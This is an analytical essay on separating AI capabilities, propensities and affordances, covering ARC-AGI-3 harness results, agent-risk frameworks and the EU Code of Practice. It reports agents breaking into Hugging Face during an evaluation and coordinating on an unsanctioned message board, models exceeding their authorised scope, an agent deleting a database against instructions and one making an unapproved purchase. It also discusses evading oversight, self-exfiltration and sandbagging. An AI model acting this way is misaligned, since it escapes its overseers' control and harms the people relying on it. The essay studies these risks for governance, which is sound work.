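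The estimates mostly rose with the prompted level. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the two was 0.9 or higher, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. This is encouraging because only the instructions changed, not the models' weights. But it only shows that the method can detect a tendency deliberately created with a prompt, which is easier than measuring the subtler tendencies that models have by default.

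For introversion, however, only four of the twelve models reached a correlation of 0.9, and NVIDIA's Nemotron reached only 0.12. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe this as resistance to the prompts, but nearly all of it comes from one of the seven prompts. When they told Nemotron to be as introverted as possible, the estimate put it near the extraverted end of the scale. Without that prompt, Nemotron's correlation would be about 0.9.

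One possible reason is that the method records only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose. Extreme introverts and extreme extraverts both fail a question whose ideal band is in the middle, so the method can place a model at the wrong end of the scale. GPT-4o's estimate under the same prompt had a margin of error so large that the estimate was almost meaningless. Recording which wrong option a model chooses might fix some of these cases.

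Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, is a harder case. Prompts to make confident pronouncements on unfamiliar subjects made it less prudent, but its estimates never reached the overconfident half of the scale. The correlation was still 0.95 because it reflects whether the estimates rise steadily, not whether they reach the prompted level. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't say whether the model lacked the ability to follow the prompts or resisted them. Easy questions don't solve this, because following an unusual instruction also takes some ability.

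The same model's estimated risk aversion was −2.79 without a system prompt, which is extremely reckless, and 1.33 with a prompt that asked for no preference either way. It seems unlikely that both reflect a stable attitude to risk. A model this small may misjudge what the gambles are worth, in which case even these questions were too hard for it. A tester could check this by borrowing the honesty benchmark's approach and neutrally asking the model what each option is worth on average before asking it to choose.

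### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

If propensities affect results separately from capabilities, knowing both should predict which questions a model will get right better than knowing capabilities alone. To test this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues labelled each question with the level it requires of 18 abilities, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. They trained a program to predict from these labels whether a given model would answer correctly. Then they added labels for propensities, such as how much overconfidence a question tolerates, and trained the program again.

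They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

The first test used 360 questions. The models couldn't answer half of them from the text provided and should have declined those. With only the ability labels, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on how overconfident the system prompt told the models to be. Adding labels for overconfidence raised the average by a little under 0.02.

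The second test used six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and LSAT admission tests, which nobody had designed to measure propensities. The gain depended on whether the program had already seen questions from the same benchmark:

| Questions used to test the program | Gain in AUROC from propensity labels | p-value | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar benchmarks | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
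| Questions from an unfamiliar benchmark | +0.019 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the propensity labels made no difference. The first gain could easily be chance, while the second probably isn't. The second gain is still small, with the program putting about 19 more pairs per 1,000 in the right order. The p-value may also be too low, because its calculation treats the twelve models as independent although they come from only four families.

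The benefit may have been greater on unfamiliar benchmarks because the program had less other information to use. With familiar benchmarks, it could learn from the ability labels alone what kind of questions each benchmark contains and how well the model tends to answer them.

A more important caveat is that the extra labels describe the questions, not the models. A label for overconfidence might mark questions that look answerable but aren't, and these may be harder in a way that the 18 ability labels miss. Predictions would then improve because the labels describe difficulty better. So the result supports the view that ability labels omit something useful, but it is weaker evidence that they omit the model's propensity.

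Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether they needed the whole ideal band or only its midpoint. Two questions can both have a midpoint of zero even though one has an infinitely wide band, because risk aversion is irrelevant to it, and the other has an extremely narrow band, because it requires a perfectly neutral attitude. On the 360 questions, the bands gave better predictions than the midpoints in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five. This suggests that describing how a question depends on a propensity takes more than one number, whereas one number is enough for difficulty on the capability curve.

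### Low correlation between models

Sehwag and colleagues compared how often twelve models used a forbidden tool under full pressure with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity.

Sehwag and colleagues' simulated tools remove much of the influence of capability, but the safe tool is often harder to use than the forbidden one. Before calling the safe tool, the agent often has to collect information with other tools and pass it on correctly, while the forbidden tool needs no input. A weak agent might therefore use the forbidden tool partly because it can't work out how to use the safe one. They also scored each model's competence with the tools, which should help to identify such cases.

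Twelve models are too few to establish that a correlation is low. With a measured value of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.64, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction, linking higher capability to slightly more safety in the text but to slightly more misuse in the graph's caption. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that they had a correlation of 62.1% with general ability, and noise in a measurement tends to push correlations towards zero.

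Sehwag and colleagues found that the misuse rate fell from 66.5% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 55.4% for the larger one, but rose from 68.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.0% for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opposite trends within model families can cancel out in a single correlation across all the models.

Capability can affect propensity within a model even if the two have zero correlation across thousands of models. Suppose that making an office agent twice as good at searching files also doubles the rate at which it tries to leak contracts, because it finds more of them, and that developers of better agents do more safety training, which halves that rate. Search ability and attempted leaks would then be uncorrelated across agents. But a firm that improved its agent's search without extra safety training would see twice as many attempts.

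To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to change one model's ability and measure its propensities before and after. The training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied is closer to this than a comparison between companies, because it follows a single model as it develops. But the run still changes many things at once, and if the model also becomes better at recognising tests, a drop in its measured propensity could be misleading.

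## How tools, scaffolding and computing power change capability

Suppose the firm freezes the model behind its office agent, then asks the agent whether any two of the firm's 400 contracts promise the same exclusive territory to different clients. The agent has 79,800 pairs to compare. Without a way to run code or keep notes, the model would probably lose track early on. With a tool for running code, it can write a script that compares every pair in seconds. The model's weights and its skill at writing scripts haven't changed, but the firm now gets an answer it couldn't get before.

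The model could already write the script and lacked only a machine to run it, so the tool lets it use an ability it already had. But the agent as a whole can now compare all the contracts, which is a new ability. Memory, planning loops, extra computing time and parallel copies of the model raise the same ambiguity, though they differ in how much of the result comes from the model itself.

### One model, two scores

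Some of the clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. As *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains, each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A player who completes a level in *a* moves scores

level score = (h / a)²

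where h is the number of moves that a fairly efficient human player needed. Taking twice as many moves as the human gives a score of 25%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning, tool calls and plans that the system tries out and abandons are free. This favours systems that can do a lot of work between moves.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. (A harness is the scaffolding around a model, here during a test.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

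| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Most people quote 62.7% and 99.9%, the best figure in each column, but the two come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%.

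The harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's testing policy is to leave code execution off unless it states otherwise, so a code tool doesn't explain the gap.

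The gains from memory and thinking time also depend on each other. On the Standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points, and then switching to the adapter adds another 35.9. In the opposite order, the adapter adds 80.5 points and the extra effort adds only 0.6. The total is 81.1 points either way, but how much of it is attributed to memory and how much to thinking depends on which is added first.

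Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because a system that already scores 98% has little room to improve. On harder games, extra thinking might still help a model with a good memory. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, so these games no longer distinguish the leading systems well. The smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance, since the foundation uses a single run rather than an average. Astra, for instance, oddly did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

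### What each figure measures

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This distinction has some merit, but the Standard harness is also a system, and it determines what the model forgets. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so some program has to show it each frame, pass its move to the game and select what it sees next.

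The 62.7% score therefore measures how well Astra plays when it has to fit everything it has worked out into visible notes, and the 99.9% score measures how well it plays with the memory OpenAI designed for it. The lower score is better for comparing companies, because every model is tested under the same conditions. The higher score is probably a better guide to what OpenAI's agent could do, since OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in its programming product, Codex.

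Both percentages reflect how many levels Astra finished and how efficiently it played them, so neither is the share of games it won. A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human baseline, or that it finished levels worth about 63% of the total weight as efficiently as a person and none of the others. The second reading is more likely, because ARC Prize observed that leading models generally play within the range of human efficiency once they understand a game.

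Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. According to TNW, many reports (including its own) compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Even the increase on that harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, may partly reflect better note-taking. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, with a shorthand of its own for objects, rules and planned moves. Such note-taking is a real skill, but it matters less when the harness preserves the model's reasoning.

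### Memory and the source of its contents

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn and gradually lost the evidence it needed to do so.

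With this harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

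OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is reasonable. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in context, so a harness that deletes the reasoning puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Sol's memory added only its own reasoning and a condensed record of its own play, so it let Sol use an ability it already had.

An agent's memory can also contain another model's work. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, gave Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash a set of notes that GPT-5.6 had written. Agno reported that Flash's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, and its output fell from 195,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per game to 65,000. Flash needed some ability to use the notes, but the stronger model had supplied much of the insight. If the notes described the same games, the second score is also little evidence of how fast Flash learns a new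 game, which the games were meant to measure.

The extreme case is a harness that the foundation published as a warning. It scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. It would work equally well with a poor model, because all the skill comes from the recorded moves. The office agent's memory could hold a summary that the agent wrote last week, advice from a better model, or a lawyer's finished list of conflicting contracts. A tester who records only that the agent "has memory" would miss the differences between these.

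### Code tools and planning loops

A code tool adds fast and exact calculation, which language models often lack. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then others for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such programs are particularly valuable in this test because the system can try a thousand moves in its own simulation without any of them counting against its score.

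Astra wrote these programs itself, so the code tool mostly let it act on its understanding of the game. By contrast, if the firm buys a program that finds conflicting contracts and the agent only has to run it, most of the ability comes from whoever wrote the program. The firm could check this by connecting a much weaker model to the same program. If the weaker model did equally well, the original model wasn't contributing much.

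A code tool doesn't guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of only 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in a loop with tools for running commands and handling files. ARC Prize's own figure for the model, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was 30.16%. OpenClaw and the Strands toolkit may have run with models of very different strength, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to scaffolding alone.

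A planning loop is software that prompts the model to make a plan, carry out a step, check the result and revise the plan. It can improve results a great deal without making the model better at any single step. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole job in 0.9^10, or 35%, of attempts. If the loop catches every mistake and lets the model retry that step once, the success rate rises to 99% per step and 90% for the job. If the loop catches only half the mistakes, the job succeeds 57% of the time. The model itself may catch the mistakes, in which case the loop again relies on an ability the model already had.

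But people write these loops and may put their own knowledge into them. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, and tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

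*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough to win, so its zero on TR87 didn't come from the format of the test. This seems right. The paper also concludes that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The evidence for that is weaker, because TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the harness apparently carried over to at least one game. The two results do show that a harness can be decisive for one task and useless for another that looks much the same.

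NVIDIA reports an even larger effect, saying its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. However, the 100% was scored on the public games and the baseline on a separate set that the foundation keeps unpublished. The foundation first described the public games as easier than the unpublished set and now says they are harder, so it's unclear which way the mismatch biases the comparison. The foundation also keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because it can't rule out that agent designers have studied those games.

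The effect on software work may be smaller. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra, running inside Codex, scored 67 on an index of coding agents. That put it level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, despite its very large lead over Opus 5 on the games. The same article mentions a cheap harness that "collapsed" a league table of AI threat by the consultancy Booz Allen, so danger rankings of models may also depend on the scaffolding the testers used.

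### Computing time and parallel copies

Extra thinking time is perhaps the clearest case of a model using an existing ability, because the model writes all the additional reasoning itself, without outside knowledge. Even so, with many pages of reasoning a model may be able to solve a problem that it would almost never solve in a one-line reply. An analyst interested in quick replies would call that a new ability, but one interested in what the weights can support would not.

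Parallel copies of an agent can all attempt the same problem or divide the work. If each attempts the problem alone, a rare success becomes likely, as it does with repeated attempts, but somebody still has to recognise it. Dividing the work saves time. Suppose the office agent needs 100 hours to review the contracts, and 10 of those hours can't be split up. A hundred copies would finish in 10.9 hours, and no number of copies could finish in less than 10. No copy is better at reading contracts than the original agent, but together they can meet a next-morning deadline that one agent would miss.

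Copies of a model with different jobs are closer to a team. The community leaderboard includes DreamTeam, in which copies in six fixed roles share files and build a working simulation of each game as they play. It scored 38.1% on the public games and cost $18,000. The score measures the whole team's performance, and some of the credit should go to the people who chose the roles.

### The model or the whole system

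Sharkey and colleagues define a model's absolute capabilities as covering every hypothetical set-up, so none of these additions changes them. This definition is consistent, but it makes absolute capabilities very hard to measure. If later reports of nearly 100% for the same unchanged model are right, a provider that took 30% as Claude Opus 5's ability at such games in July 2026 would have been badly wrong.

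Treating the whole system as the unit of analysis solves that problem, because a tester can measure the system in front of her. But her results apply only to that system, not to one with a different tool or to a stolen copy with better scaffolding.

The line between a model and its scaffolding also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Outside researchers first added this technique to GPT-3 as scaffolding. OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as part of its o1 model. The foundation expects other good ideas to be built into models in the same way. When that happens, the measured ability of "the model" goes up, even if customers who were already using the technique see no improvement. The foundation also can't always check where the line is, because a company's model may be using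 tools behind the interface that outsiders can't see.

### Two ways of sorting tools and abilities

Two frameworks from 2025 try to separate capabilities from affordances for people who decide what an agent may do. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for policymakers by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, argues that researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. It therefore recommends acting on what surrounds the model, namely where people deploy it and which affordances and permissions it has.

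They define a permission as an authorisation to use an affordance. For example, an agent might have the affordance of opening a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them. They advise granting an affordance only if the task requires it, considering every action it could make possible, and restricting permissions to the minimum. A deployer can do most of this without waiting for better tests of the model.

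The second step still requires some knowledge of the model, because a strong model can do far more with a command line than a weak one can. Stix and colleagues are therefore right to say only that their approach "largely" avoids the open questions about capabilities.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework sorts things almost the other way round. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define capabilities as the actions that an agentic system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. They count as affordances both the system's components (the language model, tools, instructions and memory) and its design, which includes access controls and monitoring. The same item can therefore belong to opposite categories:

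| Item | Stix and colleagues | Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | Part of the system that has the capabilities | Affordance |
| Certain prompts and a database of stored text | Part of the system that has the capabilities | Affordance |
| Internet access | Affordance | Capability |
| Running code | Affordance | Capability |
| Giving work to other AI agents | Affordance | Capability |
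| Limits on what the agent may do | Permission | Affordance |

The two schemes differ mainly because they start from different units. Stix and colleagues ask what the model, with a few things closely attached to it, could do in ideal conditions, while Khoo and colleagues ask what the finished agent can do now. This is much like the difference between absolute and contextual capabilities. Combining the schemes could mislead an auditor. If a report based on Stix and colleagues' scheme said that a new internet connection "adds no capability", the auditor could wrongly skip the controls that Khoo and colleagues' scheme ties to internet access.

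The Singapore scheme has practical advantages for an organisation. Many different search tools allow the same action, and one code-management tool may allow dozens of actions, so a list of actions stays shorter and lasts longer than a list of products. It is also easier for people without technical training to understand. However, an entry such as "code execution" records whether an agent can run code, not how well it programs, so two agents with very different models can look the same on that entry. The scheme also gives little information about a model that has no tools yet but would be dangerous with them, a case that Stix and colleagues' scheme describes easily.

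### Affordances that nobody meant to give

Both frameworks include things an agent could use to gain further affordances. Khoo and colleagues count changing an agent's permissions as a capability. Stix and colleagues describe an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords, and so could give itself more computing power or higher privileges. If the office agent has such access, the firm's list of its affordances covers only the ones it starts with.

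Like Sharkey and colleagues, Stix and colleagues worry that a very capable system could persuade people to give it more access. They add that future systems might also get around the restrictions in ways nobody can foresee now.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated in separate runs, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A list of the agents' affordances drawn up before the test would have left out the board and therefore their ability to coordinate.

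This takes skill, but a model also has to be inclined to go beyond what it has been given. After the incident, OpenAI built a test in which models face difficult or impossible tasks and may be tempted to exceed their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra did far better than Sol at the puzzle games, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily overstep more often. But this is only one test, designed around a known incident, and Astra might behave differently given another kind of opportunity.

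Access can also bring out behaviour that nobody saw without it. Stix and colleagues mention an agent that deleted a whole database although its instructions forbade it to modify the code. They also mention Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Tests of the same models without access to a database or a way to pay could not have revealed either problem. The restriction was an instruction in the first case and a trained habit in the second, so both depended on the agent's tendency to obey. If Operator had needed a payment code that only the user knew, it couldn't have completed the purchase without asking, whatever its tendencies.

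These cases don't show whether access changes what a model is inclined to do or only lets it act on an existing inclination. The firm could test this by counting attempts instead of completed actions. It could run the agent without a mail tool and look for attempts to send messages by other means, then run it again with a dummy tool that accepts messages but doesn't deliver them. If the agent looks for a way to send the contract in both runs, it had the inclination without the tool. If it tries only when its instructions mention a mail tool, it probably got the idea from the tool. Telling the agent about a mail tool without connecting one would help to separate the effect of knowing about the tool from the effect of being able to use it.

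## Where the Code's lists overlap

If connecting a mail tool can change both what the office agent does and what it tries to do, it isn't obvious where the tool belongs in a list of risk sources. Several topics appear in more than one list in the Code's appendix, by Samwald and colleagues. The table paraphrases the main examples.

| Matter | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances and other sources |
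|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Using capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive | |
| Tools and machinery | Using tools; controlling physical systems | | Access to tools and physical systems |
| Autonomy | Operating autonomously; evading oversight | | Level of human oversight, such as degree of autonomy |
| Escape from the developer | Self-replication | "Power-seeking" | Vulnerability to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security |
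| Other AI systems | | Collusion; poor coordination or conflict | Interactions with other AI systems; access to them as tools |
| Fundamental rights | Abilities that could cause serious infringements | Disregard for fundamental rights | |

The entries on tools overlap the least. An agent may be able to write mail commands but have no mail server, or the reverse. The firm can check its own records to see whether the agent has a server, and use a dummy tool to test whether it can write the commands.

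Autonomy, the capability to work for a long time without help, is harder to separate from the level of oversight, which is how much freedom the firm allows. The firm doesn't fully control the level of oversight if the agent is good at evading it. If the firm requires approval for every email but the agent finds a mail password among the files, the agent can send email without approval, and there is less oversight than the firm's records state. A server's vulnerability to exfiltration also depends partly on the skill of the model running on it, because the Code's glossary counts a model transferring its own weights as exfiltration.

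Deception needs both an ability and a tendency, but the glossary defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. One of its examples is a model that detects a test and underperforms. Such a model has to recognise the test, which the appendix lists under self-reasoning, and be both able to underperform convincingly and inclined to do so. The definition also doesn't require the model to know the truth. A model that confidently invents contract terms could meet it, although the honesty benchmark described earlier would not count a sincere mistake as a lie. The propensity list has a separate entry for "hallucination", so the same false statement could fall under two entries on that list.

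### Entries that could belong elsewhere

The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, although most accounts of capability include reliability. On those accounts, the office agent's failures at writing and sending emails show the limits of its capability.

The Code's choice is defensible if reliability means consistency. Suppose one agent always finds the termination clause in the same 80 of 100 contracts and never in the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of finding it in any contract. Both score about 80%, but the first has a limited ability and the second has an ability that it doesn't always show. The firm could tell them apart by running each agent ten times on every contract. It could also improve the second agent's results by taking the most common answer from several runs, which wouldn't help the first.

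Another reason may be that capabilities and reliability affect risk differently. More of any listed capability generally means more risk, whereas lower reliability makes accidents more likely but makes a model less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. A provider therefore has to specify which risk it means before it can say whether unreliability is good or bad.

The third list includes vulnerability to the removal of guardrails. This makes sense if the guardrail is a filter outside the model. But if the guardrail is training that makes the model refuse, the vulnerability is a property of the weights, namely how easily further training can reverse a propensity. OpenAI measured something close to this when it retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing. The third list's opening sentence does cover "model properties", but capabilities and propensities are model properties too, so the phrase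 doesn't distinguish this list from the other two.

The placement may come from the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Act lists the possible removal of safeguards alongside autonomy, access to tools and release strategies as influences on systemic risk. The Code's drafters may have kept these together without meaning to say what kind of property each one is.

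The last entry on the third list, inappropriate use, depends on the other two lists by definition. Its example is using a model for applications that "do not match its capabilities or propensities". To judge whether giving the office agent unsupervised work is inappropriate, an assessor has to know how well it does the work and how often it tries to leak contracts.

### Provisions that combine the categories

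Other parts of the Code often combine items that the appendix lists separately. Its description of the loss-of-control risk, for example, puts self-replication and self-improvement in the same sentence as misalignment and power-seeking. In its published answer on AI agents, the European Commission similarly refers providers to entries on autonomous operation and long-term planning from the capability list, and to entries on tools, oversight and interactions with other AI systems from the third list. The Commission also points providers to the rules on elicitation, and calls its views on agents preliminary.

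Elicitation under the Code aims to draw out the full range of a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. This aim suits capabilities better than propensities. The top of a propensity's range is the rate of the behaviour in the conditions most likely to provoke it, which could be thousands of times the ordinary rate.

The two minimum requirements, to match malicious users and to match expected use, partly correct this. In the earlier table of invented leak rates, a tester would follow the first by testing the agent with instructions to leak, and the second by testing it in normal use. The Code requires both but doesn't say that one is for capability and the other for propensity. A provider that combined them in a single set-up, such as a version without refusals connected to its customers' tools, would learn little about how the released version behaves. The Code also requires the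 provider to report the risk with safeguards in place next to the risk with the model fully elicited, and comparing them should make such a gap in the testing visible.

The same rules require testers to minimise deception during tests, including sandbagging, so even a capability test has to deal with a possible propensity.

The definition of "model" adds a further complication, because in risk assessment it generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A provider can summarise their capabilities by taking the best result from any version. Propensities don't combine this way, because a version trained to comply with everything and a public version that refuses harmful requests have no meaningful shared refusal rate. Versions with different tools also have different affordances. But when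 the Code compares two models, "model" means a single version of each.

### What the classification decides

The three lists have little legal force of their own. Samwald and colleagues describe the entries as "non-exhaustive, potential" sources for identifying risks. The provider first compiles possible risks and then considers their nature and sources. It must assess the four named risks in any case, so it can't avoid assessing one by arguing that an entry is on the wrong list. The Code also allows the steps of risk analysis to overlap and repeat, which suits sources that act together.

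A provider would probably still find it hard to justify ignoring an entry altogether, because each list begins with a form of "include". The glossary defines "including", and other grammatical forms of the word, as introducing the minimum that a term covers.

The distinction has more effect in provisions that mention some categories and not others:

| Provision | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances |
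|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Named | Named | Named |
| Risk tiers | Required | Optional | Not named |
| Exemption from the security commitment | Only criterion | Not named | Not named |
| Examples of triggers for lighter interim tests | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Examples of grounds for reviewing the provider's framework | Named | Named | Not named |
| Examples of grounds for updating the model report | Named | Named | Named |
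| Comparison with a safe reference model | Named | Named | Named |

Some of these differences are practical. A new tool is a good trigger for a test because the provider already knows about it, whereas the provider may learn of a new capability only by testing.

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. This test ignores propensities, which is sensible if the danger is a human thief, who could retrain the stolen model or download the better one. It is less convincing if the danger is that the model might copy itself out of the developer's systems, because the more capable public model could lack that propensity.

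The most important difference is that the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Code treats this link as essential. Among the characteristics that only contribute to a risk being systemic, the Code lists dependence on capabilities and on reach, but not on propensities.

A propensity therefore seems able to create a systemic risk in the legal sense only if it is connected to advanced capabilities. A tendency to resist shutdown might qualify because a more capable model could act on it more effectively. The connection is harder to make for the office agent's preference for suppliers with men's names, because a much weaker model could have the same bias. Whether a propensity qualifies depends partly on whether "specific to" means that the capabilities cause the risk or only that the risk arises in models that have them.

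In their statement on the European Commission's publication of the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it ask the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had criticised this narrow scope a few months earlier in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that assessing only risks that strictly emerge from high-impact capabilities leaves out fundamental-rights risks that the Act recognises, such as harmful bias. The final Code includes fundamental rights among its types of risk and bias among its propensities, but discrimination is not one of the four named risks.

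The definition's wording has also drawn criticism. In a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis warns that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" could cause confusion about the source of a risk. The paper's title is a question about whether providers will exploit the ambiguity.

### Risk tiers and comparisons between models

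Measure 4.1 of the Code (Samwald et al.) also defines risk tiers primarily by capabilities, but it permits risk estimates and "other suitable metrics", so a provider can include affordances. In practice it probably has to, because a tier must be measurable, and "can copy itself to another server" isn't measurable until someone specifies the model's network access and computing time.

For loss of control, two models can reach the same capability tier despite having different propensities. Suppose both succeed at copying themselves in half of their attempts when told to try, but one often tries unprompted and the other never does. The provider may choose whether this difference affects their tiers. Basing the tier on capability alone is more cautious for the second model, because it doesn't rely on a propensity that testers may have measured badly, but it could hide a real difference between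 the two. Even this tier would depend partly on a propensity, because the success rate measures reliability, which the appendix lists as a propensity.

Under the Code's rules for "similarly safe or safer" models, a provider can avoid some requirements, such as external evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model for the risk in question. The model must have no materially different risk scenarios, no higher scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known differences in capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that would foreseeably materially increase the risk. It makes little difference which category an entry belongs to, because the comparison includes all of them. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, which should cover several small changes that are dangerous only together.

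The benchmark condition appears to be written for capabilities. A lower score on a test of weapons knowledge is reassuring, but a lower score on an honesty test means that the model lies more. Read literally, the condition would let a less honest model pass and stop a more honest one. The Code's instruction to interpret its provisions according to their purpose should prevent this. A provider can also skip the six-monthly report if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". The same instruction should stop a provider from relying on the "or" to skip the report when only the affordances have stayed the same.

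### Checklist or division of work

If the appendix is read as a checklist, overlap is mostly useful. A security team working through the third list and a training team working through the propensities could both notice that a model might copy itself to an outside computer. If each team overlooks this problem one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25. The advantage disappears if each team assumes the other is handling the problem.

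On this reading, omissions matter more than duplicates. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, asked the drafters in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) to add model concentration and homogeneity to the sources. ALLAI worried that if fewer and fewer models inform more and more decisions, a single model's errors can spread through countless applications. The final list of sources includes neither, although a provider can still consider them because the list is open. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, another comment on the first draft, warned that an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" might handle some systemic risks badly. The contextual entries on the final Code's third list partly address this, but a provider often can't see how its customers use the model.

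The appendix can also be read as a plan for dividing the work. Suppose one team tests how well the office agent writes emails, a second uses a questionnaire to ask whether it would leak a contract, and a third lists its tools. All three can finish without anyone checking whether the agent starts trying to leak contracts once it has a mail tool. The required description of the model could encourage this if a provider puts the capabilities, propensities and affordances it must cover under separate headings.

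A provider that followed the rest of the Code carefully would probably find the problem, because it has to match the tools that customers will use, run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and trace how harm could occur. However, no provision specifically requires a test of how one category changes another. The third list has an entry on interactions, but it refers to interactions between AI systems.

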